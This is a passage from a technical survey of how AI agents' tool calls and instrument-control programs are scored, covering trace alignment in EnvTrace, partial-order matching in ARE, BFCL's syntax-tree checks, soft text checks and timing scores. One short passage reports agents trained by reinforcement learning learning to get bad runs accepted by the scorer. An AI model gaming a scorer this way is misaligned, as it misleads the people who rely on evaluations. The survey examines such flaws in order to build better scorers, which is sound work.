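To measure how much speed matters, the team also ran the time-critical tasks with every action taking exactly one second. GPT-5's score with high reasoning effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.2% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could evidently work out what to do in about a third of the tasks, but not quickly enough.

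The time a model takes to respond matters when an agent reads each measurement before choosing the next, since the sample may keep heating or drying in the meantime. It has no effect on the trace if the beamline script is complete before the run starts.

### Repeatability

A trace is useful as a reference only if the same program produces it again. *ARE* repeats a run exactly if the starting state is the same and so is the *seed*, a number that fixes a program's random choices. The agent can still vary, so Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) run every scenario three times in *Gaia2*, the later paper on the platform's benchmark. EnvTrace's simulator itself varies slightly, because its devices send updates independently and at slightly different times.

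To test repeatability on a large scale, Gupta and colleagues ran each program three times with identical seeds. They removed programs whose traces were empty or differed between runs, which was about 75% of them. That figure includes programs that produced no trace at all, so it doesn't measure how many behave unpredictably. It is also approximate, since 1.3 million of the original 4 million files remained, which is about a third rather than a quarter.

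Programs that behave inconsistently can be discarded when collecting training data, but a scorer can't discard a model's answer for this reason, because the inconsistency may be the fault it should catch. It can still apply the filter to its reference programs. If three runs of a reference produce different values or a different order, the task needs fixing before any model attempts it. Repeated runs of one program measure variation in the simulator, so measuring variation in the model requires asking it for new programs.

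### When there is no working backend

When nobody has built a simulator, a language model has to simulate the tools. The simplest approach, used in *OccuBench* (2026), is to give the model the starting state and let it track changes through the conversation so far. But the model may invent facts, and *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes how one invented account or payment can carry through every later step. The paper proposes keeping a separate, written-out state that includes only facts that were there at the start or that a permitted command created.

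Chuang and colleagues, at PayPal, use such a written-out state for scoring. Each of their 208 scenarios lists the user's goal, the facts in the system and the expected final state. One language model simulates the tools, and another infers the current "proxy state" after every call. The second model rereads the whole history each time, so that one mistake doesn't automatically carry over into the next state. A third model compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with the outcome specified in the scenario.

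The judge model flagged invented information from the simulated tools in 1.33% of runs. The rate rose to 3.61% when the weaker GPT-4o tracked the state, and also rose when the team removed facts from the scenarios. Human reviewers found 92% of 50 intermediate states correct. That may be accurate enough for a final-state check, but it is a weak basis for a trace, because if errors were independent, all ten states in a ten-step run would be correct only 43% of the time.

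The abstract puts agreement between human and model judges at over 90%. The detailed results show that two experts and the model all agreed on whether the goal was met in 82.7% of cases. The figures may be compatible, because agreement among three judges is harder to reach than agreement between two. (The paper gives the sample as 50 conversations, but 82.7% isn't possible with 50.)

The scores also depend on which models act as simulator and judge. Across three set-ups, GPT-5's success rate ranged from 75.8% to 86.6%, and one smaller model's fell from 65.6% to 53.8%. The order of the five agents stayed the same in all three, so the method seems better at ranking agents than at measuring how often they succeed.

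Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested language models as simulators more strictly. They gave seven models the exact current state, a command and the code that carries it out, and asked for the reply and the resulting changes. When the right answer was "no change", the models got the state right at least 97% of the time, but so would a simulator that never changed anything. When the state did change, DeepSeek-V3.2's results were much worse:

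| Number of changes | Correct reply | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

In the first two rows, the agent would usually see the right reply while the state behind it was wrong. The test is strict, because one wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong, and some fields, such as times, may be impossible to infer from the information given. The models also ran without extended reasoning. Even so, these results are a good reason not to let a language model keep the record if ordinary code can do it.

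*MCP-Persona* (2026) offers a way to do that without building the simulator by hand. A language model is given recorded calls to the real tools, including failed ones, and writes a program that imitates them. The program then stores and updates the state, so the model can't invent a payment halfway through a run. The program may still imitate a tool incorrectly, but it will make the same mistake every time. This makes the mistake easier to find than an occasional error, because conformance tests against the real tool can catch it before scoring starts.

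## Comparing two sequences of state changes

Running the reference solution and the generated program gives the scorer two traces to compare. If it compares them by position, first entry with first and second with second, one harmless extra state change near the start shifts every later entry, and a nearly perfect run looks wrong from there on. *Alignment* avoids this by pairing the entries that correspond before counting errors.

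The technique is older than code-writing models. Researchers in process mining, who study how an organisation works from the logs its software keeps, were using it by 2012 to find where recorded steps departed from expected ones. Van der Vleuten and colleagues cite that work and later studies that align the trace of a real machine with that of its simulated copy. Aligning traces in this way could also help check the simulator that a scorer depends on.

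### Pairing the entries

EnvTrace does the pairing with `SequenceMatcher`, a general tool for comparing sequences from Python's *difflib*, a module in the language's standard library. The procedure has five steps:

1. Reduce each trace to the names of its process variables, leaving out the values.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of names that occurs in both traces, and pair those entries. If there is a tie, take the run that starts earliest in the reference.
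3. Repeat step 2 on the parts to the left and right of that run until no names match.
4. Pair whatever remains between the matched runs, in order. A reference entry without a partner is missing from the program's trace, and a program entry without a partner is extra.
5. Compare the values within each pair.

The shutter task from earlier is small enough to work by hand. Its reference trace is (motor, 10), (shutter, open), (shutter, closed). The program that opens the shutter too early makes the same three changes in a different order. The longest run of names in both traces is "motor, shutter", which gives this alignment:

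| Reference | Early shutter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| – | shutter, open | extra |
| motor, 10 | motor, 10 | match |
| shutter, open | shutter, closed | wrong value |
| shutter, closed | – | missing |

One swapped command has produced three errors. Comparing names and values together would pair the two "shutter, closed" entries and give two matches instead of one. But matching names first usually pairs a motor sent to −10 with the reference's move to +10, so the scorer can report the mistake as a wrong position.

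According to its manual, `SequenceMatcher` tends to produce results that "look right" to people but are not always the smallest set of differences. The results can also depend on which sequence comes first. In the manual's example, comparing "tide" with "diet" finds one matching letter, while comparing "diet" with "tide" finds two. A scorer should therefore always pass the reference sequence in the same position.

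Long traces have a more serious problem, because when a sequence has at least 200 items, Python by default treats any item that makes up more than about 1% of it as junk. This speeds up the comparison of text files, where very common lines carry little information, but a trace consists almost entirely of a few names repeated many times. A nine-by-nine grid scan written like the twelve-point reference would produce 251 entries, and every name except the exposure time would count as junk. The matcher can't start a new run on a junk name, so after the first difference it may never line the traces up again. Setting the option `autojunk` to False prevents this.

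### From pairs to a score

The *match rate* is the share of rows in the alignment that match in both name and value:

$$\text{match rate}=\frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches}+\text{mismatched pairs}+\text{missing}+\text{extra}}.$$

The early-shutter program gets 1/4. The *full score*, which is the behaviour score in the earlier tables before multiplication by 100, combines the match rate *m* with a timing score *t*. If the task involves heating, it also includes a temperature score *h*:

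$$\text{full score}=\begin{cases}0.8\,m+0.2\,t & \text{without heating}\\0.6\,m+0.2\,t+0.2\,h & \text{with heating.}\end{cases}$$

All three parts range from 0 to 1. The match rate has the largest weight because van der Vleuten and colleagues consider a wrong operation or value a more basic failure than a difference in pace.

*Strict accuracy*, the yes-or-no version of the score, requires both traces to have the same number of entries, every pair to match, and timing and temperature to stay within fixed limits. A single extra entry fails a program, so Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning could average 90.7 on the complex tasks with a strict accuracy of only 48.3%. If its passing programs scored close to 100, its failing ones averaged about 82.

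A misspelt command shows how partial credit works. The task is to move a thin film by 5.8 and align it, and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote `sam.aligned()` where the command is `sam.align()`. The reported match rate of 0.5 fits a reference trace with two entries, one for the motor's new position and one marking the call to the alignment routine. The program made the move, but the misspelt command doesn't exist, so the second entry is missing. The timing score is 1.0, which gives

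$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1.0=0.600.$$

The perfect timing score is generous because EnvTrace calculates timing only from matched entries, and a single matched entry has no interval to compare. The program therefore gets 0.2 for timing on a task it didn't finish. In a task with heating, the same match rate and a perfect temperature score would give an overall score of 0.70.

To help people read these numbers, van der Vleuten and colleagues reviewed traces and proposed rough bands. A score above 0.9 usually means a reliable program, and one between 0.7 and 0.9 often means a largely correct program with minor flaws. A score below 0.6 almost always means that the program failed at its main purpose. Applied to the shutter task, with perfect timing on the matched entries, the bands give mixed results:

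| Program | Match rate | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 9 on the way to 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Goes to 100, then back to 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Opens the shutter too early | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The early opening correctly falls in the failing band. But the harmless stop and the dangerous trip get the same score, because each adds one motor entry. The software that van der Vleuten and colleagues released after the study can treat a dangerous move separately. Its documentation includes an example of a custom safety check that sets the whole score to 0 if the program fails it.

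### Two scans of the same map

The twelve-point map scan is a harder test because a correct program can differ from the reference in most of its motor moves. The reference measures one column at a time, from bottom to top. GPT-5's program measures one row at a time and reverses direction after each row. Athene-v2's program is nearly a copy of the reference, but its relative moves take it far outside the requested area. Starting from (0, 0), it measures only three of the requested points: (0, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.6).

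| | GPT-5's zigzag | Athene-v2's relative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requested points measured, starting at (0, 0) | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Match rate | 0.600 | 0.469 |
| Timing score | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| Full score | 0.654 | 0.531 |

The zigzag scores 0.8 × 0.600 + 0.2 × 0.871 = 0.654. The strict check rejects both programs. A valid scan and a useless one are only 12 points apart on the 100-point scale, and the valid scan is about 5 points ahead of the program that never aligned its thin film.

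The reference trace has 38 entries and the zigzag's has 36. The longest run of names they share is "detector, detector, vertical motor, detector, detector, horizontal motor", where each pair of detector entries is one exposure starting and ending. In the reference, this run covers the third exposure, at (0, 0.4), a move up to 0.6, the fourth exposure, and a move right to 0.15. In the zigzag, it covers the third exposure, at (0.3, 0), a move up to 0.2, the fourth exposure, and a move left to 0.15. Five of the six entries in the run match in value as well as name. But for both exposures, the sample's position differed between the two traces, and the two moves to 0.15 agree by coincidence.

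Repeating the search on both sides gives 40 rows:

| Result | Rows |
|---|---|
| Match | 24 |
| Same motor, different position | 4 |
| Two different devices paired | 6 |
| Missing from the zigzag | 4 |
| Extra in the zigzag | 2 |

Of the 24 matches, 22 are the detector starting or stopping, one is the exposure time, and one is the coincidental move to 0.15. The 22 detector entries make up 11 pairs of exposures, but only the first pair was taken at the same point. The other ten pairs earn full credit because an entry such as (detector, 1) records that an exposure started but not where the sample was.

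Athene-v2's program benefits in the same way. Its match rate corresponds to 23 matches in 49 rows. Working through its code by hand also gives 23 matches, but in 48 rows, and 20 of those matches are detector entries. Both programs take twelve one-second exposures, which account for most of their scores.

Suppose a program starts at (0, 0) and takes all twelve exposures without moving the sample. Every entry it produces matches one in the reference, and only the 13 motor moves are missing. Its match rate is 25/38, or 0.658, which is higher than the valid zigzag's. Its full score would depend on timing, but no cut-off on the match rate alone can accept the zigzag and reject this program.

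Van der Vleuten and colleagues call the zigzag's score a mismatch with the reference rather than an error, and they suggest that a simulator with realistic X-ray data could compare the measurements themselves. Calling it a mismatch is fair when reading one trace beside its code, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the score, since 0.654 could come from a valid program or a broken one. The researchers seem to make a mistake here themselves. They write in their summary that, among the open-source models, only the Athene models consistently executed this scan correctly, which is not true of the Athene-v2 program they published.

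A better alignment method wouldn't solve this. The released software lets users replace `SequenceMatcher` with other methods, including Needleman–Wunsch, which searches for the best-scoring alignment overall. But any such method has to keep both traces in their original order, so it can pair at most six of the zigzag's twelve exposures with reference exposures at the same points.

#### Starting somewhere else

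The zigzag is valid only from (0, 0). When the stage starts at (1, 1), the number of correct points falls from twelve to none, but the match rate falls only from 0.600 to 0.548. The zigzag loses its one coincidental motor match, and the reference's two extra moves to reach the origin have no counterparts, which leaves 23 matches in 42 rows. Adding starting states helps only if the scorer distinguishes harmless differences from harmful ones.

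### Adding more references

EnvTrace allows for valid alternatives by scoring a program against several references and keeping the best score. If one reference were a zigzag in the same order as GPT-5's, GPT-5's program would score close to 1 when started from (0, 0). That reference should begin by moving to the origin with absolute commands, because adopting GPT-5's program as the reference would make its hidden assumption about the starting position part of the standard.

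Using several reference traces works well when a task has two or three sensible solutions, such as staying at the last position or returning to the first. It works less well for a map, because the scan can start at any of four corners, go by rows or by columns, and run in one direction or zigzag, which makes 16 orders. The stage can then either stay put or return, which doubles the count to 32 traces, far more than the handful of references in an EnvTrace task.

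Sequences can also differ by harmless detours. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes moved the sample from 0.15 back to 0 before going on to 0.3. The detour takes slightly longer but doesn't change which points the program measures, and nobody would think to write a reference that includes it.

Extra references can also help wrong programs. Adding a reference can never lower a program's highest score, so a broken program may score higher because it happens to resemble the new one. The released software reports which reference gave the best score. This is worth recording, and programs that match an unusual reference are worth checking.

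### Requiring only the order that matters

Another remedy is to replace the single reference sequence with a *partial order*, which requires some steps to come before others but lets the rest happen in any order. For example, an agent may have to create a calendar event before emailing its details to two friends, but it can email the friends in either order.

The scorer in *ARE* works this way. Its reference is the annotator's list of writes and their dependencies, and it compares that list with the agent's writes as follows:

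1. It counts how often each tool occurs in both lists, and fails the run if any count differs.
2. It sorts the reference actions so that each one comes after its "parents", the actions it depends on.
3. For each reference action in turn, it looks for an unused agent action with the same tool and equivalent details.
4. It accepts the pair only if all the parents already have partners, and those partners came earlier in the agent's run.
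5. It passes the run if every reference action finds a partner.

In the calendar example, the emails can be sent in either order after the event is created, but sending one before then fails because its parent action, creating the event, has no earlier match. Some actions must also happen within a set time of their parents.

The scorer gives no partial credit, so an agent that misses one step fails even if it gets most of the others right. But the procedure assumes that no two different sets of writes are equally correct. An agent that reaches the same result with one more write, or with a different tool, fails the first check, before the scorer compares any details.

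Instrument code often breaks this assumption. In the shutter task, the scorer would correctly reject the early opening, because the shutter opens before its parent, the motor move, has happened. It would also correctly reject the trip to 100, because that program moves the motor twice instead of once, but it would reject the harmless stop at 9 for the same reason.

The zigzag would also fail at the first step, because it uses relative moves where the reference uses absolute ones, and this scorer treats those as different tools. Counting state changes instead of commands removes that difference, but the counts still differ. The reference trace has 2 horizontal moves and 11 vertical ones, while the zigzag's has 8 and 3. Relaxing the order requirement isn't enough as long as every motor move counts as a goal. The user asked for measurements at twelve points, and the moves are only a means of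 reaching them.

### Twelve points in any order

The scorer can instead turn each trace into a list of measurements. It goes through the entries in order, tracks each motor's latest position, and records the positions whenever an exposure starts. It also needs the stage's starting position, since a motor already in place leaves no entry. The reference's first five entries after the exposure time become two measurements, one at (0, 0) and one at (0, 0.2).

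For the map scan, the rule is that the program must measure each of the points in

$$\{0,\;0.15,\;0.3\}\times\{0,\;0.2,\;0.4,\;0.6\}$$

exactly once, for one second, and take no exposures anywhere else. Comparing the positions requires a small tolerance, because the zigzag's return to 0 appears in the log as about 0.0000000000000004. The rule gives much clearer results than the match rate:

| Program | Match rate from (0, 0) | Correct points from (0, 0) | Correct points from (1, 1) |
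|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.000 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5's zigzag | 0.600 | 12 | 0 |
| Athene-v2's relative moves | 0.469 | 3 | 0 |
| Twelve exposures without moving | 0.658 | 1 | 0 |

From (0, 0), the zigzag passes and the other two programs fail. From (1, 1), only the reference passes. Whether the zigzag should pass overall depends on whether the instruction says the stage is already at the origin.

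The scorer can extract the measurements from the reference trace in the same way and compare the two lists, ignoring order, so nobody has to type in the twelve points for every task. The task's author only has to decide whether the order matters. Scans also don't need a large collection of references, because all 32 traces above and Grok's detour reduce to the same list of measurements.

The list leaves out everything between measurements. A program could send the stage to 100 between two points and still pass, so limits on where the motors may go have to remain as separate conditions. Somebody also has to choose the right unit for the list. For a heating experiment, each measurement should include the temperature as well as the position, while for a robot that carries samples, the unit might be a delivery.

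Alignment is still useful after a program fails because it shows where the motor positions first went wrong, whereas a list of measurements may show only that nine points are missing. In Athene-v2's program, the first error is the second vertical move, which goes to 0.6 instead of 0.4. The next move goes to 1.2 instead of 0.6, which suggests the program made relative moves that kept adding up.

Measurements can also have dependencies. Suppose a scientist wants an image of a calibration sample before the map and another after it, to check whether the detector has drifted. The first calibration image is the parent of all twelve map points, and the twelve points are the parents of the second image. The scorer can enforce this order with *ARE*'s matching procedure, using measurements in place of tool calls, while accepting the map points in any order.

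## Checking parameter values

After pairing a reference entry with an entry from the program's trace, the scorer must check whether the two values agree. A scorer that compares function calls instead of traces makes the same check for each argument. Strict equality is a poor default because adding 0.1 and 0.2 in floating-point arithmetic can give 0.30000000000000004 instead of 0.3. But a rule loose enough to allow different wordings of an email would also accept a wrong account number.

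The scorer therefore needs a rule for each parameter, and the data type alone doesn't determine which rule is right. Order number 1041 and motor position 10.41 are both numbers, but only the position can be nearly right. Identifiers such as order numbers, email addresses and device names need an exact match, and so do choices from a short list, such as "Buy" or "Sell".

### Numbers, units and dates

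For a measured quantity, a common rule accepts the value *v* if it is close enough to the reference value *v\**:

$$|v-v^*|\le\max(a,\;r\,|v^*|).$$

Here *a* is an absolute tolerance in the variable's unit, and *r* is a relative one. With *a* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01, a target of 10 allows values from 9.9 to 10.1. The absolute tolerance matters near zero, because a purely relative tolerance allows no error when the target is 0.

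In their strict yes-or-no check, van der Vleuten and colleagues use an absolute tolerance of 0.001. For the match rate, they describe matching values only as "identical". The map scan uses millimetres, so the tolerance is a thousandth of a millimetre, far smaller than the scan's steps of 0.15 and 0.2 mm. If the same software recorded positions in metres, the tolerance would be one millimetre, which is larger than the whole map, so any point on the map would match any other. Each variable needs its own tolerance, larger than the variation between repeated runs of the reference and smaller than the smallest error that would spoil the result.

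Traces make units easier to handle because a motor's position has the same unit whatever unit the program used in its calculations. If a program confuses micrometres with millimetres and sends the motor to 300 instead of 0.3, the trace shows 300. Function calls need more care because `move(300, "um")` and `move(0.3, "mm")` request the same move, so the scorer should convert both to one unit before comparing them.

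Time zones cause the same kind of mistake, which can be in the reference itself. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained a system to pick a suitable language model for each request, using scored function calls from several benchmarks. One of these was *CONFETTI* (2025), a set of conversations in which an assistant has to call functions. In one conversation, the user wants an appointment at 4:20 pm Eastern time. The reference booked 09:20 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) instead of 20:20, so a scorer using it would reject the correct time.

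Quantities and dates can also be absolute or relative. For motor moves, as in the zigzag scan, comparing traces instead of calls removes the difference. For dates, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined seven benchmarks in *UniToolCall* and found that one, ACEBench, converts "tomorrow" into a date, while another, HammerBench, keeps the relative expression. They removed tools with time-related parameters, which avoids unfair comparisons but leaves dates untested.

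Some requests don't contain enough information to determine the value. In 85 of CONFETTI's 506 entries, the user gave an incomplete date, such as "fly on the 25th of December", but the reference required a particular year, such as 2023. Agarwal and colleagues added the missing information to the requests. This is better than accepting any year, which would also pass a booking for the wrong year.

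### How BFCL compares function calls

Comparing calls is useful when nobody can run them. Agarwal and colleagues had to score calls to thousands of tools, many of them private, and could not build a simulator for each. The best-known method for comparing calls comes from Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley.

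In one BFCL task, the user wants to know the sales tax on purchases in three cities. For the first purchase, the allowed answers might look like this:

```
calculate_sales_tax
    purchase_amount:  30.45
    city:             "Chicago" or "CHI"
    state:            "Illinois" or "IL"
```

The scorer parses the model's output into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and then makes four checks:

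1. The function's name must match.
2. Every required parameter must be present, and the call must not add parameters that the reference doesn't have.
3. Each value must have the type given in the function's description, such as a number or text.
4. Each value must be in the list of allowed answers for that parameter.

Unlike CodeBLEU's tree comparison, this one includes the values, so it rejects −10 in place of +10.

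When a task needs several independent calls, as the sales-tax task does, their order doesn't matter. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, instructs a judge model to apply the same rule when scoring BFCL's parallel calls.

#### Correct calls that fail

The AST rule can reject a correct call if the list of allowed answers is incomplete or the comparison is too rigid. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a search for books, in which the generated call and the reference contain the same keywords in a different order:

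```
generated:  keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"]
reference:  keywords=["mystery", "haunted house"]
```

BFCL's checker compares lists item by item, so it rejects the call, even though the order of search terms makes no difference here. In another example, the reference for a list of top players has `limit=50, page=0`, and the model wrote only `limit=50`. The function's description lists 0 as the default for `page`, so the two calls do the same thing, but the checker rejects the shorter one because `page` is missing.

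To fix these problems, Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker that fills in documented defaults and ignores the order of simple lists. They ran both checkers on the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat:

| Dataset | Accepted by BFCL's checker | Accepted by the tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn tasks | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| Glaive | 44.0% | 88.5% |
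| xLAM-60K | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| CONFETTI | 0.0% | 53.2% |

On BFCL's own tasks, the choice of checker makes little difference. The gaps on the other datasets come partly from formats that BFCL's checker doesn't support. For example, the checker crashes when a function's description uses the standard type "object" (a group of named fields), and then counts the call as wrong even if the call is identical to the reference. Anyone who uses this checker for new tools should first run the reference calls through it, since all of them ought to pass.

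The table shows where the checkers disagree, but not which one is right, and a tolerant rule can introduce errors. Agarwal and colleagues describe their checker as ignoring order in every flat list, so it would treat the coordinates [0.3, 0.6] and [0.6, 0.3] as equal and accept a move to the wrong place. Whether order matters depends on the parameter, so the person who writes the task has to specify it for each parameter.

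#### Wrong calls that pass

The AST rule can also accept a call that does the wrong thing, because it doesn't check the current state. If the only allowed answer to "move the motor to +10" is the earlier `motor.move_by(10)`, a model that writes this call passes even when the motor doesn't start at 0.

Ignoring the order of calls causes similar errors. In one of the datasets that Agarwal and colleagues used, a model might have to open a folder with `cd` and then print a file with `cat`. If it reverses the two commands, it looks for the file in the wrong folder, but a rule that ignores order still accepts the pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore scored that dataset with a version of their checker that compares the calls in order.

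#### Running the calls instead

For conversations with several turns, BFCL runs the calls in a simulated environment, such as a file system or a trading account. As Agarwal and colleagues describe the rule, a turn is correct if it meets two conditions:

- The final state is the same as the state that the reference calls produce.
- Every result that the reference calls return also appears among the results of the model's calls.

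In one of these tasks, the model must buy 150 shares at the current price. The reference looks up the price, 457.23, and places the order. A model that orders 1,500 shares, or sells instead of buying, leaves a different order in the account and fails. Evaluators don't have to list the allowed ways of writing the call, and a failed call doesn't count against the model if it recovers. For the eight models tested, 12% to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call.

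The condition on results catches a model that changes the right things but never looks up information the user asked for. It can also wrongly fail a model that found the share price through a different function. If that function's reply contained other details as well, the reference's result might not appear in the model's record.

#### Which BFCL score to use

BFCL has changed so much that a score means little without its version and category. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the software page of the Berkeley project that runs the benchmark, lists four versions. The first introduced single and parallel calls with AST scoring, and the second added functions and requests from companies and open-source contributors. The third added conversations with several turns. The fourth, announced in July 2025, added web search, memory and tests of whether a model can handle different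 output formats. It was still the latest version listed with the March 2026 software release.

A high overall score can therefore hide weak results in the categories that matter for a particular use. The software also counts skipped categories as 0 in its summary scores, so the summary scores from a partial run don't measure the model's accuracy.

AST matching is enough for a single call with a known set of right answers and no lasting effect. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified version of the benchmark, includes a task that calls `calc_binomial_probability` with the number of attempts, the number of successes and the chance of success, each of which has one obvious value. Running the call is still slightly more accurate, because a model could count failures instead of successes and use the chance of failure, which gives the same probability from different arguments.

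### Free text and mixed checks

No list of allowed answers can cover every good way to write an email. Several scorers therefore use *hard checks*, which require an exact match, for some parameters and *soft checks*, which accept a similar value, for others. CONFETTI divides them by data type. It requires an exact match for function names and most values, but scores text values with AlignScore, a model that measures how well two texts agree.

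The scorer in *ARE* checks parameters differently depending on their purpose. When an agent replies to an email, the identifier of the original message must exactly match the one in the reference action, because otherwise the reply could go to the wrong person. A language model then judges the text of the reply. It receives the user's request, the agent's text, the reference text and guidelines for that tool, which for emails include checking the signature.

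The Meta team compared this mixed scorer with a language model that judged the whole run alone, using 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Of the runs that the mixed scorer accepted, 99% were real successes, compared with 53% for the judge alone. The mixed scorer also used ordinary code to check the order and timing of actions, so the exact checks on values account for only part of this improvement. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that a language model labelling function calls often accepted calls whose values were slightly wrong, and they went back to comparing syntax trees.

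Liang and colleagues use a soft check that needs less computation. Their scorer first puts both calls into a standard form, for example by rewriting dates as year-month-day, turning the text "40.7128" into a number, and converting text to lowercase without spaces or punctuation. The call passes if the results are identical. Otherwise, the scorer calculates ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, and accepts the call if the score is at least 0.7.

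Liang and colleagues call the second step "semantic matching", but ROUGE-L doesn't measure meaning. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Three invented messages show the problem:

| Reference text | Generated text | ROUGE-L | Result at 0.7 |
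|---|---|---|---|
| Do not open the shutter | Open the shutter | 0.75 | accepted |
| Do not open the shutter | Keep the shutter closed | 0.44 | rejected |
| Meet at the north gate at 3 pm | Meet at the north gate at 4 pm | 0.88 | accepted |

The first message means the opposite of the reference and the third has the wrong time, but both pass, while the only correct message fails. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would reject the first message but not the third, and no cut-off would accept the correct message without also accepting the other two.

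A soft check can be more misleading if it scores all the arguments together. The arguments of the share order, written out as words, are "order type Buy symbol OMEG price 457.23 amount 150". Changing "Buy" to "Sell" leaves eight of the nine words unchanged, so the score is 0.89.

Putting calls into a standard form can also cause false passes. Liang and colleagues remove digits from tool names, so `motor1_move` and `motor2_move` would count as the same tool. If a number arrived as text and the scorer removed punctuation before converting it to a number, "-10" would match "10".

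On single-turn tasks, the model that Liang and colleagues trained chose the right tools 93.8% of the time. Only 31.8% of its calls also had exactly the right arguments, while 52.8% counted as correct under the soft check. The 21-percentage-point difference probably includes both good paraphrases and wrong values. The 93.0% in the paper's abstract comes from a single training run and measures only tool choice.

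Soft checks are also easier to exploit. The Meta team used the *ARE* scorer to train agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for runs that the scorer accepted. Some agents learned to get bad runs accepted, so the team added another soft check, which tests whether the agent's messages make sense overall.

It is safer to limit the soft check to the wording and check the facts in the text separately. For the meeting message, the scorer could extract the place and time and compare them exactly, then use a language model to judge whether the rest of the message has the right meaning.

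### When small and serious errors get the same score

Even a scorer that correctly identifies every wrong value can give a misleading result, because it may count all wrong values equally. Suppose the reference moves a motor to +10, starts an exposure, ends it and returns the motor to 0. That makes four state changes. If a program goes to −10 but does everything else correctly, three of the four entries match, so the match rate is 0.75. With perfect timing, its EnvTrace score is

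$$0.8\times0.75+0.2\times1=0.80.$$

A program that goes to 10.01 also gets 0.80. The first program photographs the wrong part of the sample, while the second is off by a distance that may not be visible in the image. Under the rough bands that van der Vleuten and colleagues propose, both programs count as largely correct with minor flaws.

The problem gets worse with longer traces. If one move in the 38-entry map scan goes to −10 and everything else matches, the score is 0.98, well inside the band for reliable programs.

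#### Weights

One remedy is to give some entries more weight than others. If each motor move in the four-change example counts five times as much as each detector entry, the total weight is 12, and a wrong move subtracts 5. The match rate falls to 7/12, or 0.58, and the score to 0.67. But the score is the same whether the program moves the motor to −10 or 10.01, so it also has to depend on the size of the error. The scorer could give full credit for an exact position and reduce the credit steadily to zero for an error of 1 mm or more. The program that goes to 10.01 would then score almost 1, and the one that goes to −10 would still get 0.67.

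The size of an error is only a rough guide to its harm, however. An error of 2 mm may be harmless in one direction and cause a collision in the other, and there is no meaningful distance between "Buy" and "Sell". Somebody who knows the equipment has to set the weights. Weights also have little effect on the scores of long traces. With the same fivefold weight on motor moves, a map scan with one move to −10 still scores 0.96.

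#### Limits that fail the run

For serious errors, a limit that fails the whole run is more reliable than a weight, as with the earlier limit on the motor's position. The scorer also has to apply the limit to extra entries that the alignment left unmatched, since an unexpected move may be dangerous. Tasks in *ARE* can include such checks as "validation events", which test for broken constraints while the simulation runs.

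A limit on the stage's position catches −10 only if that position is forbidden. If the stage can safely go there, the program does no damage but photographs the wrong place. The task's author should also mark the values that determine whether the task succeeded, such as the position at the start of each exposure, and fail any run that gets one of them wrong. For the share order, an upper limit on the amount could stop a purchase of 1,500 shares, but stopping a sale would require checking that the order type matches the one requested.

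#### Reporting wrong values separately

Limits don't catch errors that nobody anticipated, so it also helps to report wrong values separately from the overall score. Liang and colleagues report tool choice and argument accuracy separately, which shows that their model's main weakness is the arguments. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing errors in function calls, divides parameter errors into wrong times, missing arguments and incorrect values. Each failed request gets only one label, so when a call contains two mistakes, one may go unrecorded.

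For instrument code, a list of every wrong value is more useful than a category:

```
motor   expected +10   got -10    difference 20
```

The ratio between the two numbers often suggests the cause of the error. A ratio of −1 points to a wrong sign, 10 to a misplaced digit or decimal point, and 1,000 to a confusion of units such as millimetres and micrometres. A reader can see that this program made a different kind of mistake from one that went to 10.01, even though both scored 0.80.

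## Checking timing and gradual change

A program can set every device to the right value in the right order and still act at the wrong moment. In the earlier example of a sample that should be at 200°C, the program took an image with the right position and exposure, but two minutes too early.

On an instrument, the time between one effect and the next matters more than how soon the program finishes. A program that skips a necessary wait finishes sooner and ruins the measurement, but an extra tenth of a second spent calculating the next position usually does no harm.

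### EnvTrace's timing score

To score timing, van der Vleuten and colleagues take the state changes that matched in the alignment and compare when they happened in the two runs. They plot the program's times against the reference's and fit a straight line through the points. The two runs can start at different times of day, because that only moves the line up or down. The *timing score* has four parts:

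$$t=0.4\,R^2+0.2\,S_{\text{slope}}+0.2\,S_{\text{duration}}+0.2\,S_{\text{interval}}.$$

*R²* measures how closely the points follow the line, and is 1 if they all lie on it. The slope *b* is the program's overall pace, so 1.2 means that the program takes 20% longer than the reference. *D* is the time from the first matched event to the last, and *d* is the wait between one matched event and the next. With asterisks for the reference's values, the other three parts are

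$$S_{\text{slope}}=\max(0,\;1-|b-1|),\qquad S_{\text{duration}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|D-D^*|}{0.25\,D^*}\right),$$

$$S_{\text{interval}}=\max(0,\;1-e),\qquad e=\text{mean of }\frac{|d_i-d_i^*|}{d_i^*}.$$

The strict yes-or-no check uses the same four measurements. To pass, a program needs an *R²* of at least 0.90, a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, a total duration within 25% of the reference's, and a mean interval error *e* of at most 100%.

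### A slow program and a rushed one

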